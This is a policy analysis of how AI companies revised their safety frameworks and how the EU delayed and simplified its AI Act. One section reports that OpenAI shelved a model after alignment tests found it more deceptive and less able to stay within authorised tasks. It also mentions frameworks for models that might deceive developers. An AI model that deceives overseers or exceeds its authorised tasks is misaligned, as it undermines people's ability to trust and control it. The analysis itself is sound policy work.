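| 3.1, April 2026 | "Doubling" of AI progress defined; freedom to pause stated | Readers had found the wording unclear | Mostly clarified |
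| 3.2, April 2026 | An independent trust can demand outside review and must approve the reviewers | None in the changelog | Tightened |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons redefined | Closer match to the threat | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI research threshold narrowed; fewer staff see full Risk Reports; redactions must be disclosed | The threshold had been hard to define; some information was too sensitive to share widely | Mostly loosened |

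Anthropic released version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy after a review in which it admitted four shortfalls. For example, it had finished one set of evaluations three days after the three-month limit, and it had not designed some tests to establish the required sixfold buffer, which was meant to ensure that a model stayed well short of a dangerous capability until the next test. The new version extended the limit to six months and removed the buffer. Anthropic's reasons were plausible, and the law did not require it to publish its failures. But a rule puts little pressure on a company that revises it to match what it managed to do.

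The timing of version 2.2 is harder to defend. It took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the security standard. The revision widened an exclusion that had covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. It may well have been right about the risk, but people outside the company had too little time to contest the change before the release.

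Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made the largest change. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised that Anthropic would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe until adequate safeguards were in place. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

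Anthropic argues that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen". That weakens the case for dropping its commitment to pause, because it could have kept the commitment until the situation arose. Version 2.0 of its framework already had a footnote allowing the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. In defence of the rewrite, a promise that a company expects to break misleads the public, and Anthropic said openly what it was giving up.

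Anthropic also took on new duties. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, admit when it considers a risk significant in absolute terms, and explain changes to its practices since the last report. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the policy itself. If the company relies heavily on the argument that its rivals are just as dangerous, the report must be approved by its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Anthropic also has a public roadmap of goals, which it will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed one of these goals, an automated system for attacking its own safeguards, on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

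Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much can depend on a definition. Since version 3.1 of its safety framework, the threshold has required a doubling in the rate of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. If ordinary progress multiplies effective compute by 9 in a year, progress would have to multiply it by about 81 to meet the threshold. Version 3.4 added that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even when AI tools make it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic reasoned that it wanted to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress might just continue. But human oversight could also weaken when steady progress depends on AI doing the research, and the new wording leaves that case out.

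Outsiders could see part of how Anthropic applied the threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told American securities regulators that it had met the threshold for AI-assisted research. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. The narrower definition therefore did not stop the company from declaring the threshold met.

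The consequences of that declaration are less clear. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold. But a day before the filing, Anthropic said it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have crossed the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. On a literal reading, the company has met the threshold but no model has yet triggered the review. METR's work went ahead anyway, but a regulator relying on this duty would want the trigger to apply to the company as well as to each model.

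### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. Under the first version, OpenAI scored each model's risk after safeguards and could release only models that scored "medium" or lower. The 2025 version has two levels, High and Critical. Before release, a model that reaches High needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI presented the change as a simplification, which is mostly fair.

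OpenAI loosened its framework when it stopped tracking persuasion, which had been one of four risk categories. It said persuasion was better handled through usage policies and rules for the model's behaviour. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company's own list of changes did not mention that it had dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models.

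Ambiguous wording can have the same effect as a revision. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, which it released in February 2026, as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied, Fortune reported, that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and it called the framework's wording ambiguous. A company that writes its own framework has an advantage in disputes over what the framework means.

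Google DeepMind has mostly tightened its Frontier Safety Framework by adding to it. The first version, in May 2024, defined "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm. In February 2025 the company recommended a security level for each and set out how it would deal with models that might deceive their developers. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to the risks covered, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework, and introduced reviews before some large internal deployments. But the February version also made some of Google DeepMind's commitments depend on what other companies did, which loosened the framework.

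### Clauses about rivals

All three companies' frameworks now include clauses about competitors that take fewer precautions, but these clauses work differently when a company cannot tell what its rivals are doing.

| Company | What the clause allows | If the evidence about rivals is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Lower safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones | OpenAI's safeguards stay |
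| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Adoption of some measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | Not settled |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Development can continue without meeting the industry-wide recommendations | Anthropic has no duty to delay |

OpenAI's clause sets four conditions for relaxing its safeguards after a rival's release. The company must rigorously confirm that the release has changed the risk, judge that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall danger, publicly announce that it is lowering them, and stay more protective than the rival. The clause places the burden of proof on the company that wants to relax its safeguards, as a good anti-backsliding clause would. Its weakness is that OpenAI judges whether the first two conditions hold. The fourth is also easy to meet if the rival has almost no safeguards.

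Anthropic's policy instead puts the burden of proof on the case for delay. It commits the company to delay development if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, or "strong evidence" that all relevant competitors can show they have contained the risk. In the second case, Anthropic must at least match their protection. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but does not commit to it.

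A third commitment is worth copying because, unlike most clauses about competitors, it lets standards rise across companies instead of fall. If a competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it.

These clauses matter to lawmakers because SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". If the leading companies all loosen their frameworks in response to one another, those best practices will weaken too, without a vote by legislators.

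### A release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November and acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

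OpenAI gave up the planned flagship release of GPT-6.1 Astra in a competitive market, although no regulator had ordered it to. This is good evidence that a company can keep to an internal standard under commercial pressure, but weaker evidence about published frameworks. The 2025 Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and had no category for ordinary deception by a model. The standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed may be one that OpenAI could lower without publishing anything. Outsiders also can't tell how far the model fell short. OpenAI says the replacement scored about the same on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. This suggests the company required the new model to be no worse than the previous one, which is a useful rule but doesn't show that the earlier level was safe.

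### Options for a rule

Publishing each revision with the reasons for it takes companies little effort, and the comparisons above would have been impossible without it. Lawmakers could strengthen this practice by requiring notice before a looser version takes effect and by barring a company from applying that version to a model it has already begun to test. The second rule would have kept the older security wording in place for Claude Opus 4. It would sometimes force a company to follow a requirement it had good reason to think mistaken, so it needs an exception for changes that an outside evaluator confirms are harmless.

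A law that makes companies publish their frameworks and punishes them for breaking their promises, but leaves the content of those promises open, also rewards vagueness, because a precise promise is easier to prove broken. Anthropic's failure to meet a three-month limit was visible only because its policy contained a number. The company's later preference for arguments over fixed lists of controls makes breaches harder to identify.

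Minimum content rules can limit how far companies weaken their own safety frameworks. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to ten subjects, but a developer could comply by honestly describing a weak approach. The EU code goes further. As Kyrychenko and colleagues explain, a signatory must set criteria for acceptable risk and must withhold, restrict or withdraw any model that fails them until better safeguards reduce the risk. Anthropic signed the code in 2025, so this commitment still binds it in the EU even though version 3.0 of its own framework dropped a similar one. However, the company still chooses the criteria. A statute could name the dangers and require, for each, a trigger, a safeguard and a statement of what the company will do if the safeguard is not ready. It should leave out test methods, which become outdated too quickly. If a legislature had copied Anthropic's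 sixfold buffer into law in 2023, it would have required a calculation that the company could not perform a year later.

If a regulator had to approve changes, a company could not loosen its framework on its own. Bank supervisors already approve banks' internal models in this way. The main objection is that approval would be too slow. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and a three-month approval process could not have kept up. It would also have delayed version 3.2, which tightened the policy. A narrower power would cover only changes that weaken the framework's coverage, duties, timing, enforcement or evidence. If the regulator did not answer within, say, 45 days, the old version would stay in force, which would give companies a reason to want a well-staffed regulator. Companies would dispute which changes weaken the framework, and a regulator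 that had approved a framework might later be reluctant to call it inadequate.

Outside audits, unlike the other options, allow someone to check whether a company follows its published framework. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. They recommend the first, which is roughly the best of current practice, for frontier AI generally. For the leading developers they recommend the second, which gives auditors deeper access and relies less on the company's word. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. Because companies usually choose and pay their auditors, they also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees public companies' auditors. Anthropic commissions a review of its procedural compliance about once a year, but that review does not assess whether the procedures improve safety.

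*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) shows both the value and the limits of access. METR saw private data and publicly disagreed with part of Anthropic's judgement. But it also reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could say that redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on them, but readers could not weigh the evidence themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation that would include testing, auditing and evaluators embedded in the companies, and said that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. Legislators who take up the idea should have the unredacted findings sent to the regulator, as the EU code already does with frameworks. They should also have the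 auditor compare each new framework with the last one and report which models the company would have treated differently under the old wording.

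## Delaying and simplifying rules, as the EU did with its AI Act

A company can loosen its own safety framework by publishing a new version, but legislators who want less protection usually have to vote for it in public. A later start date is easier to defend than a weaker duty. The EU adopted some later start dates and some weaker duties in July 2026, when it amended the AI Act through a simplification package. Officials in Brussels call such a package an "omnibus", meaning a bundle of amendments to existing laws that its sponsors present as cutting administrative burden.

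### Late standards and late authorities

The European Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025. The Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July. Without it, the duties for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants would have begun on 2 August. For eight months, companies did not know which date to plan for. Those that prepared for August spent money for little gain, so more companies may wait next time.

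In the recitals of the European Union's regulation, legislators gave two reasons for the delay. The first was that the harmonised standards were late. In May 2023, before the AI Act was final, the Commission had asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by the end of April 2025. In October 2025 the bodies agreed to shorten their procedure by skipping a final vote on drafts that national members had already approved, but the first standard still took another year.

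The other reason was that many member states missed the 2 August 2025 deadline to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. Governments had also designated few of the independent bodies that check certain high-risk systems before sale.

The two reasons are not equally strong. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Laura Caroli, who helped to negotiate the Act in the Parliament, points out that standards are voluntary and that companies can show compliance in other ways, so the Act could legally apply without standards. It can't work without national authorities to enforce it, and she considers the governments' delays the more substantial problem. The lack of standards matters mainly because it raises costs. A small company would have had to work out for itself what an "appropriate" level of accuracy means, and authorities in another country might have disagreed.

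The EU could also have helped late governments without postponing the duties. The Commission can take a member state to court for failing to carry out EU law. According to the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a compilation of governments' written comments, Germany suggested giving governments more time to set up their authorities, or a pause before such cases began, and Ireland asked for further consideration of the idea. The final law kept the governments' deadline but removed most of the consequences of missing it, because there were no high-risk duties for the authorities to enforce in August 2026.

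The delay also covered duties that need no technical standard, such as an employer's duty to tell affected workers before using a high-risk system at work. The EU's data protection authorities asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. Legislators instead postponed the whole block of articles on classification, technical requirements and the duties of providers and users. A narrower delay would have been harder to draft, because the duty to inform workers depends on the rules that define a high-risk system. But those rules could have taken effect on time, and the Commission had promised guidelines on them.

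### A conditional start or a fixed date

The proposal that the Commission sent to the European Parliament and Council would have made the start of the high-risk duties conditional.

1. The Commission would decide that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. These could include harmonised standards, common specifications and its own guidelines.
2. The duties for the uses listed in Annex III would begin six months after that decision, and those for AI in regulated products twelve months after it.
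3. If the Commission made no decision, or made it late, the duties would begin anyway on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Legislators dropped the condition and turned the Commission's two latest possible start dates into fixed ones. This delays the rules by 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for products, the longest delays the proposal allowed.

Under the conditional version, if the Commission had made its decision at the end of 2026, the Annex III duties would have applied from the end of June 2027, five months before the fixed date. That timing was optimistic, since the first standard had appeared only in October. The Commission could have relied on guidelines instead of standards, but companies would have objected that guidelines create no presumption of compliance.

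The larger difference is in the incentives. Experts from industry do much of the work of writing harmonised standards. Under a fixed date, a late standard hurts their employers, who must then comply without one, whereas under the conditional start it would have postponed their employers' duties, at least until the final dates. This matters even if nobody delays the work on purpose, because busy committee members finish sooner when they need the result.

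The Commission would also have been judging its own work, since it requests the standards, checks them and writes the guidelines. The proposal did not define "adequate", set a deadline for the decision or give the Parliament and the Council a chance to object. Companies that wanted more time could have focused their lobbying on the Commission. The data protection authorities questioned whether a movable deadline would undermine legal certainty, and Denmark and Ireland both preferred definite dates.

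The advantage of a conditional start is that companies never have to comply before the guidance exists. Denmark tried to keep this advantage with a fixed date by asking for the relevant guidance at least six months before the duties apply. The final regulation contains a weaker version. A recital tells the Commission to have support ready "in due time", but recitals are not binding, and the guidance on monitoring systems after sale is due only three months before the Annex III duties start.

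A fixed date also works only if people believe it. Legislators moved the fixed date of 2 August 2026 in the last week before it. If the remaining standards are late again, companies can make the same argument in 2027 and cite this delay as a precedent. A drafter could make the date more credible by adding a consequence for the officials responsible for lateness. For example, the law could require the Commission to adopt common specifications, which is now optional, if a standard is missing six months before the rules start to apply.

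### What the amendment changed

The regulation makes 43 numbered amendments to the AI Act and adds six articles and an annex. The table covers the changes that matter most for protection. The last column is a judgement based on comparing the adopted text with the original Act.

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Adopted law | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties | Conditional start, with final dates | The final dates only | Delay |
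| High-risk systems already on sale | Exempt, with a later cut-off | As proposed | Delay that becomes loosening |
| Marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 December 2026 | Delay |
| Intimate images without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No change | Two new bans | Tightening |
| AI Office | More systems to supervise, with powers to follow in an implementing act | More systems, with powers written into the articles | Tightening, if the office has the staff |
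| AI literacy | Duty moves from companies to governments and the Commission | Companies keep a softer duty | Loosening |
| "Safety component" | No change | Narrower definition | Slight loosening |
| Machinery | No change | Moves to the EU's machinery regulation | Neutral if the new requirements match, otherwise loosening |
| Registration of systems that providers consider exempt | Abolished | Kept, without two entries | Slight loosening |
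| Sensitive personal data used to find bias | Wider use, where "necessary" | Wider use, where "strictly necessary" | Neutral |

The two middle columns show that legislators made the proposal stricter in some respects and looser in others. They restored the registration and literacy duties in part, shortened one delay and added the bans. But they also narrowed the definition of a safety component and removed machinery from the Act's direct scope, neither of which the Commission had proposed. Amending many articles in one bill gives everyone an opportunity to add further changes.

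The bans are the clearest gain. One covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. Both apply to a provider if its system is meant to produce such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards against it. Users break the law only if they set out to make the material. Spain proposed the ban on such systems, and Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia supported its aim. Finland objected that new prohibitions would complicate the negotiations and push adoption closer to August.

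The AI Office gained exclusive supervision of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It can now inspect premises, demand access to systems, order companies to keep documents and impose fines. It can also compel cooperation with daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. The Commission had wanted to define these powers later in an implementing act, but legislators wrote them into the law itself, so a future Commission cannot reduce them on its own.

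Exclusive powers are a risk if the office does not use them. The data protection authorities worried that national authorities could do nothing if the office failed to act. The adopted text lets a national authority ask the office to investigate, and gives the office four months to agree or explain its refusal. The Commission estimated that the office's new tasks would need 53 full-time staff, 15 of them moved from other work. The regulation promises "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the annual budget.

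The literacy duty originally required companies to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently. Companies must now take measures to "support the development" of that understanding, and need not guarantee any particular level. This will make it hard for regulators to penalise a company that does very little, though they can still penalise one that does nothing.

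AI in a regulated product can be classed as high-risk because it is a "safety component". Legislators excluded systems used solely for purposes such as convenience, user assistance or better performance, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Software that only shortens the wait for a lift is therefore excluded unless a fault in it could injure somebody. This exception preserves most of the protection, although the provider decides what its system is for and will normally be the first to judge whether a failure could be dangerous.

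Legislators dropped two entries from the registration of exempt systems: a short summary of the provider's reasons for claiming the exemption and a list of the countries where it sells the system. Outsiders can still see which legal ground a provider relies on, but not the reasoning they would need to challenge it.

### How a delay becomes permanent

The AI Act has never applied fully to high-risk systems that were on the market before its rules began. Under Article 111(2), these systems are exempt until their design changes significantly. The original cut-off was 2 August 2026. When legislators postponed the rules, they also postponed the cut-off, so systems sold in the meantime can also be exempt.

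The amendment also clarifies that a system counts as being on the market from the first sale of its type and model. A company that sells one copy of a recruitment tool on 1 December 2027, the day before the high-risk duties begin, may keep selling the same version to new customers indefinitely without meeting those duties. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

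The loss of protection therefore lasts longer than the delay. If a version typically stays on sale for three years without a significant change, the last exempt versions would have left the market in August 2029 under the original dates. Under the new dates they will leave in December 2030, and customers who have already bought them can keep using them after that. The rules never apply to an exempt tool that nobody redesigns.

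AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, appears to gain even more. Its duties were delayed by one year, from August 2027 to August 2028. The cut-off for existing systems appears to have moved by two years, because it was August 2026 for products too and is now the date the duties start.

The exemption also gives a provider with a nearly finished product a reason to sell one copy before the cut-off. Afterwards, the provider has a reason to avoid any change large enough to count as significant, including one that would make the product safer. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 had this effect on power stations. It set strict standards for new plants but exempted most existing ones unless their owners modified them, and many owners kept old coal plants running for decades.

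AI products may be less prone to this, because companies update software much more often than they rebuild boilers. Many exemptions will end within a year or two if regulators treat retraining a model as a significant change, but they could last as long as the products if regulators treat it as routine maintenance. The articles leave this unclear, so the amount of protection lost to the delay will depend on the Commission's guidance and the courts.

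There is a fair argument for some exemption, since a hospital that bought a system lawfully should not have to switch it off overnight, and a provider may be unable to reconstruct records of how it trained a model years ago. But legislators set an end date for the exemption of systems for public authorities, and could have done the same for private buyers. They could also have required providers of exempt systems to report serious incidents, so that regulators could see whether the older systems were causing harm. The Act does not currently require this. The data protection authorities objected to the exemption in 2021, when the Commission first proposed the AI Act, and pointed out in 2026 that the delay would enlarge it.

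### What the critics said

EU law required the Commission to consult the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. In their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they supported the aim of easing administrative burdens, as long as doing so did not lower the protection of fundamental rights. They accepted that some of the reasons for the delay were at least partly objective and not fully under the Commission's control.

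Their strongest argument was about the duty to register exempt systems. The Commission itself estimated in a working document that abolishing this duty would help at most 1,485 companies, saving each of them €100. The total would be at most €148,500 a year, in a package that the Commission expected to save between €297 million and €433 million. The public and the authorities would no longer have been able to see which companies were exempting themselves. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) warned in a press release that this would tempt providers to claim undue exemptions to avoid public scrutiny.

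They also asked legislators to leave the literacy duty with companies, and to allow the use of sensitive data to counter bias only where "strictly necessary". The final law partly follows the first request, follows the second, and keeps the registration duty. The opinion may not have caused these changes, since some governments wanted similar things. Estonia, for example, suggested that governments should support companies with AI literacy instead of taking over the duty. But the opinion gave legislators who wanted to resist the cuts a precise list of requests and a cost figure for registration.

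The authorities doubted that a company's size, especially its number of employees, was a good guide to the harm its AI could do. A recruitment tool from a company with 50 employees can reject as many applicants as one from a company with 5,000. The amendment nonetheless extended concessions for small companies, such as simpler technical documentation and lower maximum fines, to "small mid-caps", which have up to 749 employees.

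Campaigners objected to the direction of policy more than to individual articles. *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (Armangau, 2025) reported that experts and members of the Parliament regretted the retreat from rules the EU had adopted only a year earlier. *European AI FOMO* (Bieker and Nolan, 2026) argues that fear of missing out on AI led the Commission away from its ambition to set global rules. After the law passed, The Good Lobby (2026), a civil society group, suggested that the package might have complicated matters further.

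That complaint has some support in how the Commission worked. Jean-Monnet-Saar, a European law site at Saarland University, describes how officials collected companies' "pain points" in workshops and turned them into very technical changes to a law that did not yet fully apply. Even scholars who had studied the field for years found the changes hard to interpret. Estonia told the Council that anyone who had not worked on the Act would find a recital about "implementation challenges" difficult to understand, and asked for the challenges to be specified.

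Companies had asked for more. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one for the high-risk rules. A Reuters headline attributed the proposal to "Big Tech pushback" (Mukherjee and Meijer, 2025), although many of the companies that had asked for the pause were European manufacturers and banks. Lobbying and late standards could both have led to the proposal, since the standards were late regardless of what companies wanted, and companies raised the problem with the Commission.

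In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the package, writing that the EU "only bought (itself) more time". She thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that its main problems are in its design.

- CEN and CENELEC are writing standards that apply across all sectors, and a standard that works for healthcare may be close to meaningless for policing.
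- A product may need checks under several EU laws at once. The amendment lets one body do them together, but few bodies are qualified to do so.
- Few companies can tell with confidence whether a model exceeds the compute threshold for systemic risk, which the amendment left alone.
- In "regulatory sandboxes", where companies test AI under an authority's supervision, it remains unclear who is in charge when several laws apply. Companies also get little in return for the scrutiny. Governments now have until August 2027, a year longer, to set them up.

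A provider that could not comply because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it when the new date arrives. She adds that uncertain rules favour companies with enough lawyers, money and time to handle them, so leaving the rules unclear protects nobody's rights. But she praises the ban on intimate images as a good rule that fixes a specific problem.

Raposo is right that a delay fixes nothing by itself. She is too pessimistic about the standards, because the first has now appeared, which suggests that their absence was partly a matter of time. Her argument about the shortage of qualified checking bodies is stronger. Existing bodies have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act, and no provision ensures that enough of them will. Any delay should be judged by what somebody must finish before it ends. The 2026 amendment sets such requirements for some of the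 Commission's guidance, but not for the standards.

The Commission could have tested some of these objections before making its proposal, but it did no impact assessment. It said that the changes were technical and left no policy options it could meaningfully compare. Yet the Commission proposed a conditional start and legislators chose a fixed date, so there were two options to compare. Nobody estimated how many systems would permanently escape the rules under either.

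### The sustainability package

The EU had used the same method on other laws a year earlier. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 required about 50,000 companies to report publicly on their effects on people and the environment. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 required the largest companies to look for and address human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains. On 26 February 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify both.

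The EU split the work into two bills. The first, known as "stop the clock", postponed the duties. Its stated purpose was to spare companies the cost of preparing for rules that might soon change, and the Parliament and the Council passed it in seven weeks. The second bill changed the rules, and legislators finished it in February 2026.

The second bill exempted most of the companies originally covered. The Commission had proposed exempting about 80% from the reporting duty, but legislators exempted roughly 85% to 90% by limiting it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. They also limited the due diligence duties to companies with more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in turnover, which exempted about 70%. Finally, they dropped the EU-wide rule on companies' liability to victims and the duty to adopt a plan for the transition to a low-carbon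 economy.

There was a case for some of this, because the reporting standards ran to hundreds of pages and large companies passed the questions on to small suppliers that had no duty to report. But once a reporting law no longer covers a company, the company stops supplying the evidence that could justify covering it again.

| | AI Act package | Sustainability package |
|---|---|---|
| Postponement | In the same law as the other changes | Passed first, as a separate law |
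| Companies covered | Mostly the same, apart from existing systems and some products | Down by 85–90% for reporting and about 70% for due diligence |
| Duties | Mostly the same, with two new bans | Shorter reports, no climate plans, no EU-wide liability |
| Evidence | Registration kept with fewer entries | Most companies no longer report |
| Impact assessment | None | None |

After eight civil society groups complained, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined how the Commission had prepared the sustainability proposal. In late November 2025, days after the Commission proposed the AI amendment, she found shortcomings that together amounted to maladministration.

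- The Commission's "Better Regulation" rules normally call for an impact assessment and a public consultation. The Commission can skip them in urgent cases, but it had not adequately justified or recorded the urgency.
- Before making the proposal, it had consulted mainly industry representatives, in closed meetings.
- It gave its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft. The normal period is ten working days.
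- It kept no record of checking the proposal against the EU's climate targets, as the European Climate Law requires.

The Ombudsman recommended that the Commission apply its rules on urgent proposals predictably and consistently. The findings do not bind the Commission, and the legislators finished the bill three months later.

The Commission prepared the AI amendment more openly. It received 718 responses to three consultations in spring 2025 and 513 to a call for evidence that autumn, and it also questioned small companies. The consultations dealt with digital law in general, so most respondents had no draft of the AI changes to comment on. Both packages lacked an impact assessment, which was a fault. The Commission had a better reason to hurry with the AI Act, because a date set in the law was approaching. But it had known since April 2025 that the standards were late and since August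 that the authorities were late too.

### Why the AI Act kept more of its protection

Putting the delay in the same bill as the other changes probably helped the AI Act. Without a deal between the Parliament and the Council, the high-risk duties would have started on 2 August 2026, so members of the Parliament who wanted the bans and the registration duty had leverage over governments and companies that wanted the delay. Finland's complaint about the approaching date shows that governments felt the pressure. In the sustainability package, legislators granted the delay first, which left companies with no reason to accept a compromise quickly and supporters of the original rules with nothing to trade.

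The type of change also mattered, because raising a size threshold exempts companies until legislators vote to cover them again, whereas a postponed duty takes effect on its new date without another vote. The AI amendment mostly postponed dates, but its exemptions permanently removed requirements for systems sold before the cut-off and for products outside the new definition of a safety component.

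The AI amendment also made the AI Act's level of protection the standard for judging the Commission's later changes to the duties for regulated products and machinery. The sustainability directives had no comparable standard for judging the cuts to them, though such a standard would not have bound the legislators who made those cuts.

Politics explains some of the difference too. In October 2025 the Parliament rejected its centrist groups' compromise on the sustainability bill. Three weeks later the centre-right used votes from parties to its right to pass a version with deeper cuts. Better drafting would not have prevented that. The European Central Bank had warned that the sustainability cuts would reduce the information available to investors and supervisors, so outside advice does not explain the contrast either.

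The sustainability package also shows how one delay can lead to another. Legislators moved the start of the due diligence duties from July 2027 to July 2028 while they negotiated, then to July 2029 when they finished. They have delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties once so far. The Commission is reviewing all of the EU's digital laws in a "Digital Fitness Check", which could lead to another proposal before December 2027.

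## Resisting pressure from competing countries and companies

The EU's simplification packages grew out of a worry that European companies were falling behind. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and prime minister of Italy, made the most influential case that they were in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), his report for the Commission. By his figures, the gap between American and EU output widened from about 15% in 2002 to 30% in 2023, mainly because European productivity grew more slowly, above all in technology. Only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European. Draghi counted about 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. In September 2025 he called for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules until officials better understood their drawbacks.

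### The competitiveness argument and its evidence

The economic argument is that a rule's fixed costs fall hardest on small companies, which then grow more slowly, get bought by larger rivals or move abroad. The safety argument is harder to answer. If a government slows its own developers and the same capability appears elsewhere a few months later, its citizens face the danger anyway, and the country has lost the companies through which it could have influenced the technology.

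In Washington the argument is also about power. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), which tries to limit state AI laws, begins by linking leadership in AI to national security and "dominance across many domains". Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants much more regulation but rejects a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

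The best evidence that digital rules can hurt business comes from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect and launches of new apps fell by half. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Mert Demirer and colleagues, 2024) compared European and American customers of a large cloud provider and estimated that the law raised the cost of data by about 20%. Neither study measured what people gained in privacy, and losing some of the apps may have been a good thing.

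Estimates of what the AI Act costs differ widely. In 2021 the Commission expected the requirements to add €6,000 to €7,000 to a high-risk system costing €170,000, plus up to €7,500 for checking it. A study that the Commission had ordered from the think tank CEPS estimated that a company without a quality management system might have to spend as much as €330,000 on one. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sceptical of the Act, used CEPS's cost figures to put the total cost to the economy at €31 billion over five years. CEPS objected that the calculation ignored how few AI systems would count as high-risk.

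Rules explain only a small part of Europe's lag. The gap Draghi measured opened long before the AI Act. Anu Bradford, a law professor, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that the larger causes are fragmented national markets, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty attracting skilled migrants. Draghi blames several of the same things. He estimated that Europe needs an extra €750 billion to €800 billion of investment a year, while the Commission expected its 2026 amendment of the AI Act to save companies at most €433 million. That figure excludes products that companies never launch because of the rules, so it understates the burden, but the true figure would have to be many times larger to matter much to growth.

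In *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017), a review of the research, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that strict environmental rules reduced trade, jobs and productivity in polluting industries in the short run. These effects were small compared with other influences on where companies produce. AI companies can move more easily than steelworks, so the finding may not fully apply to them.

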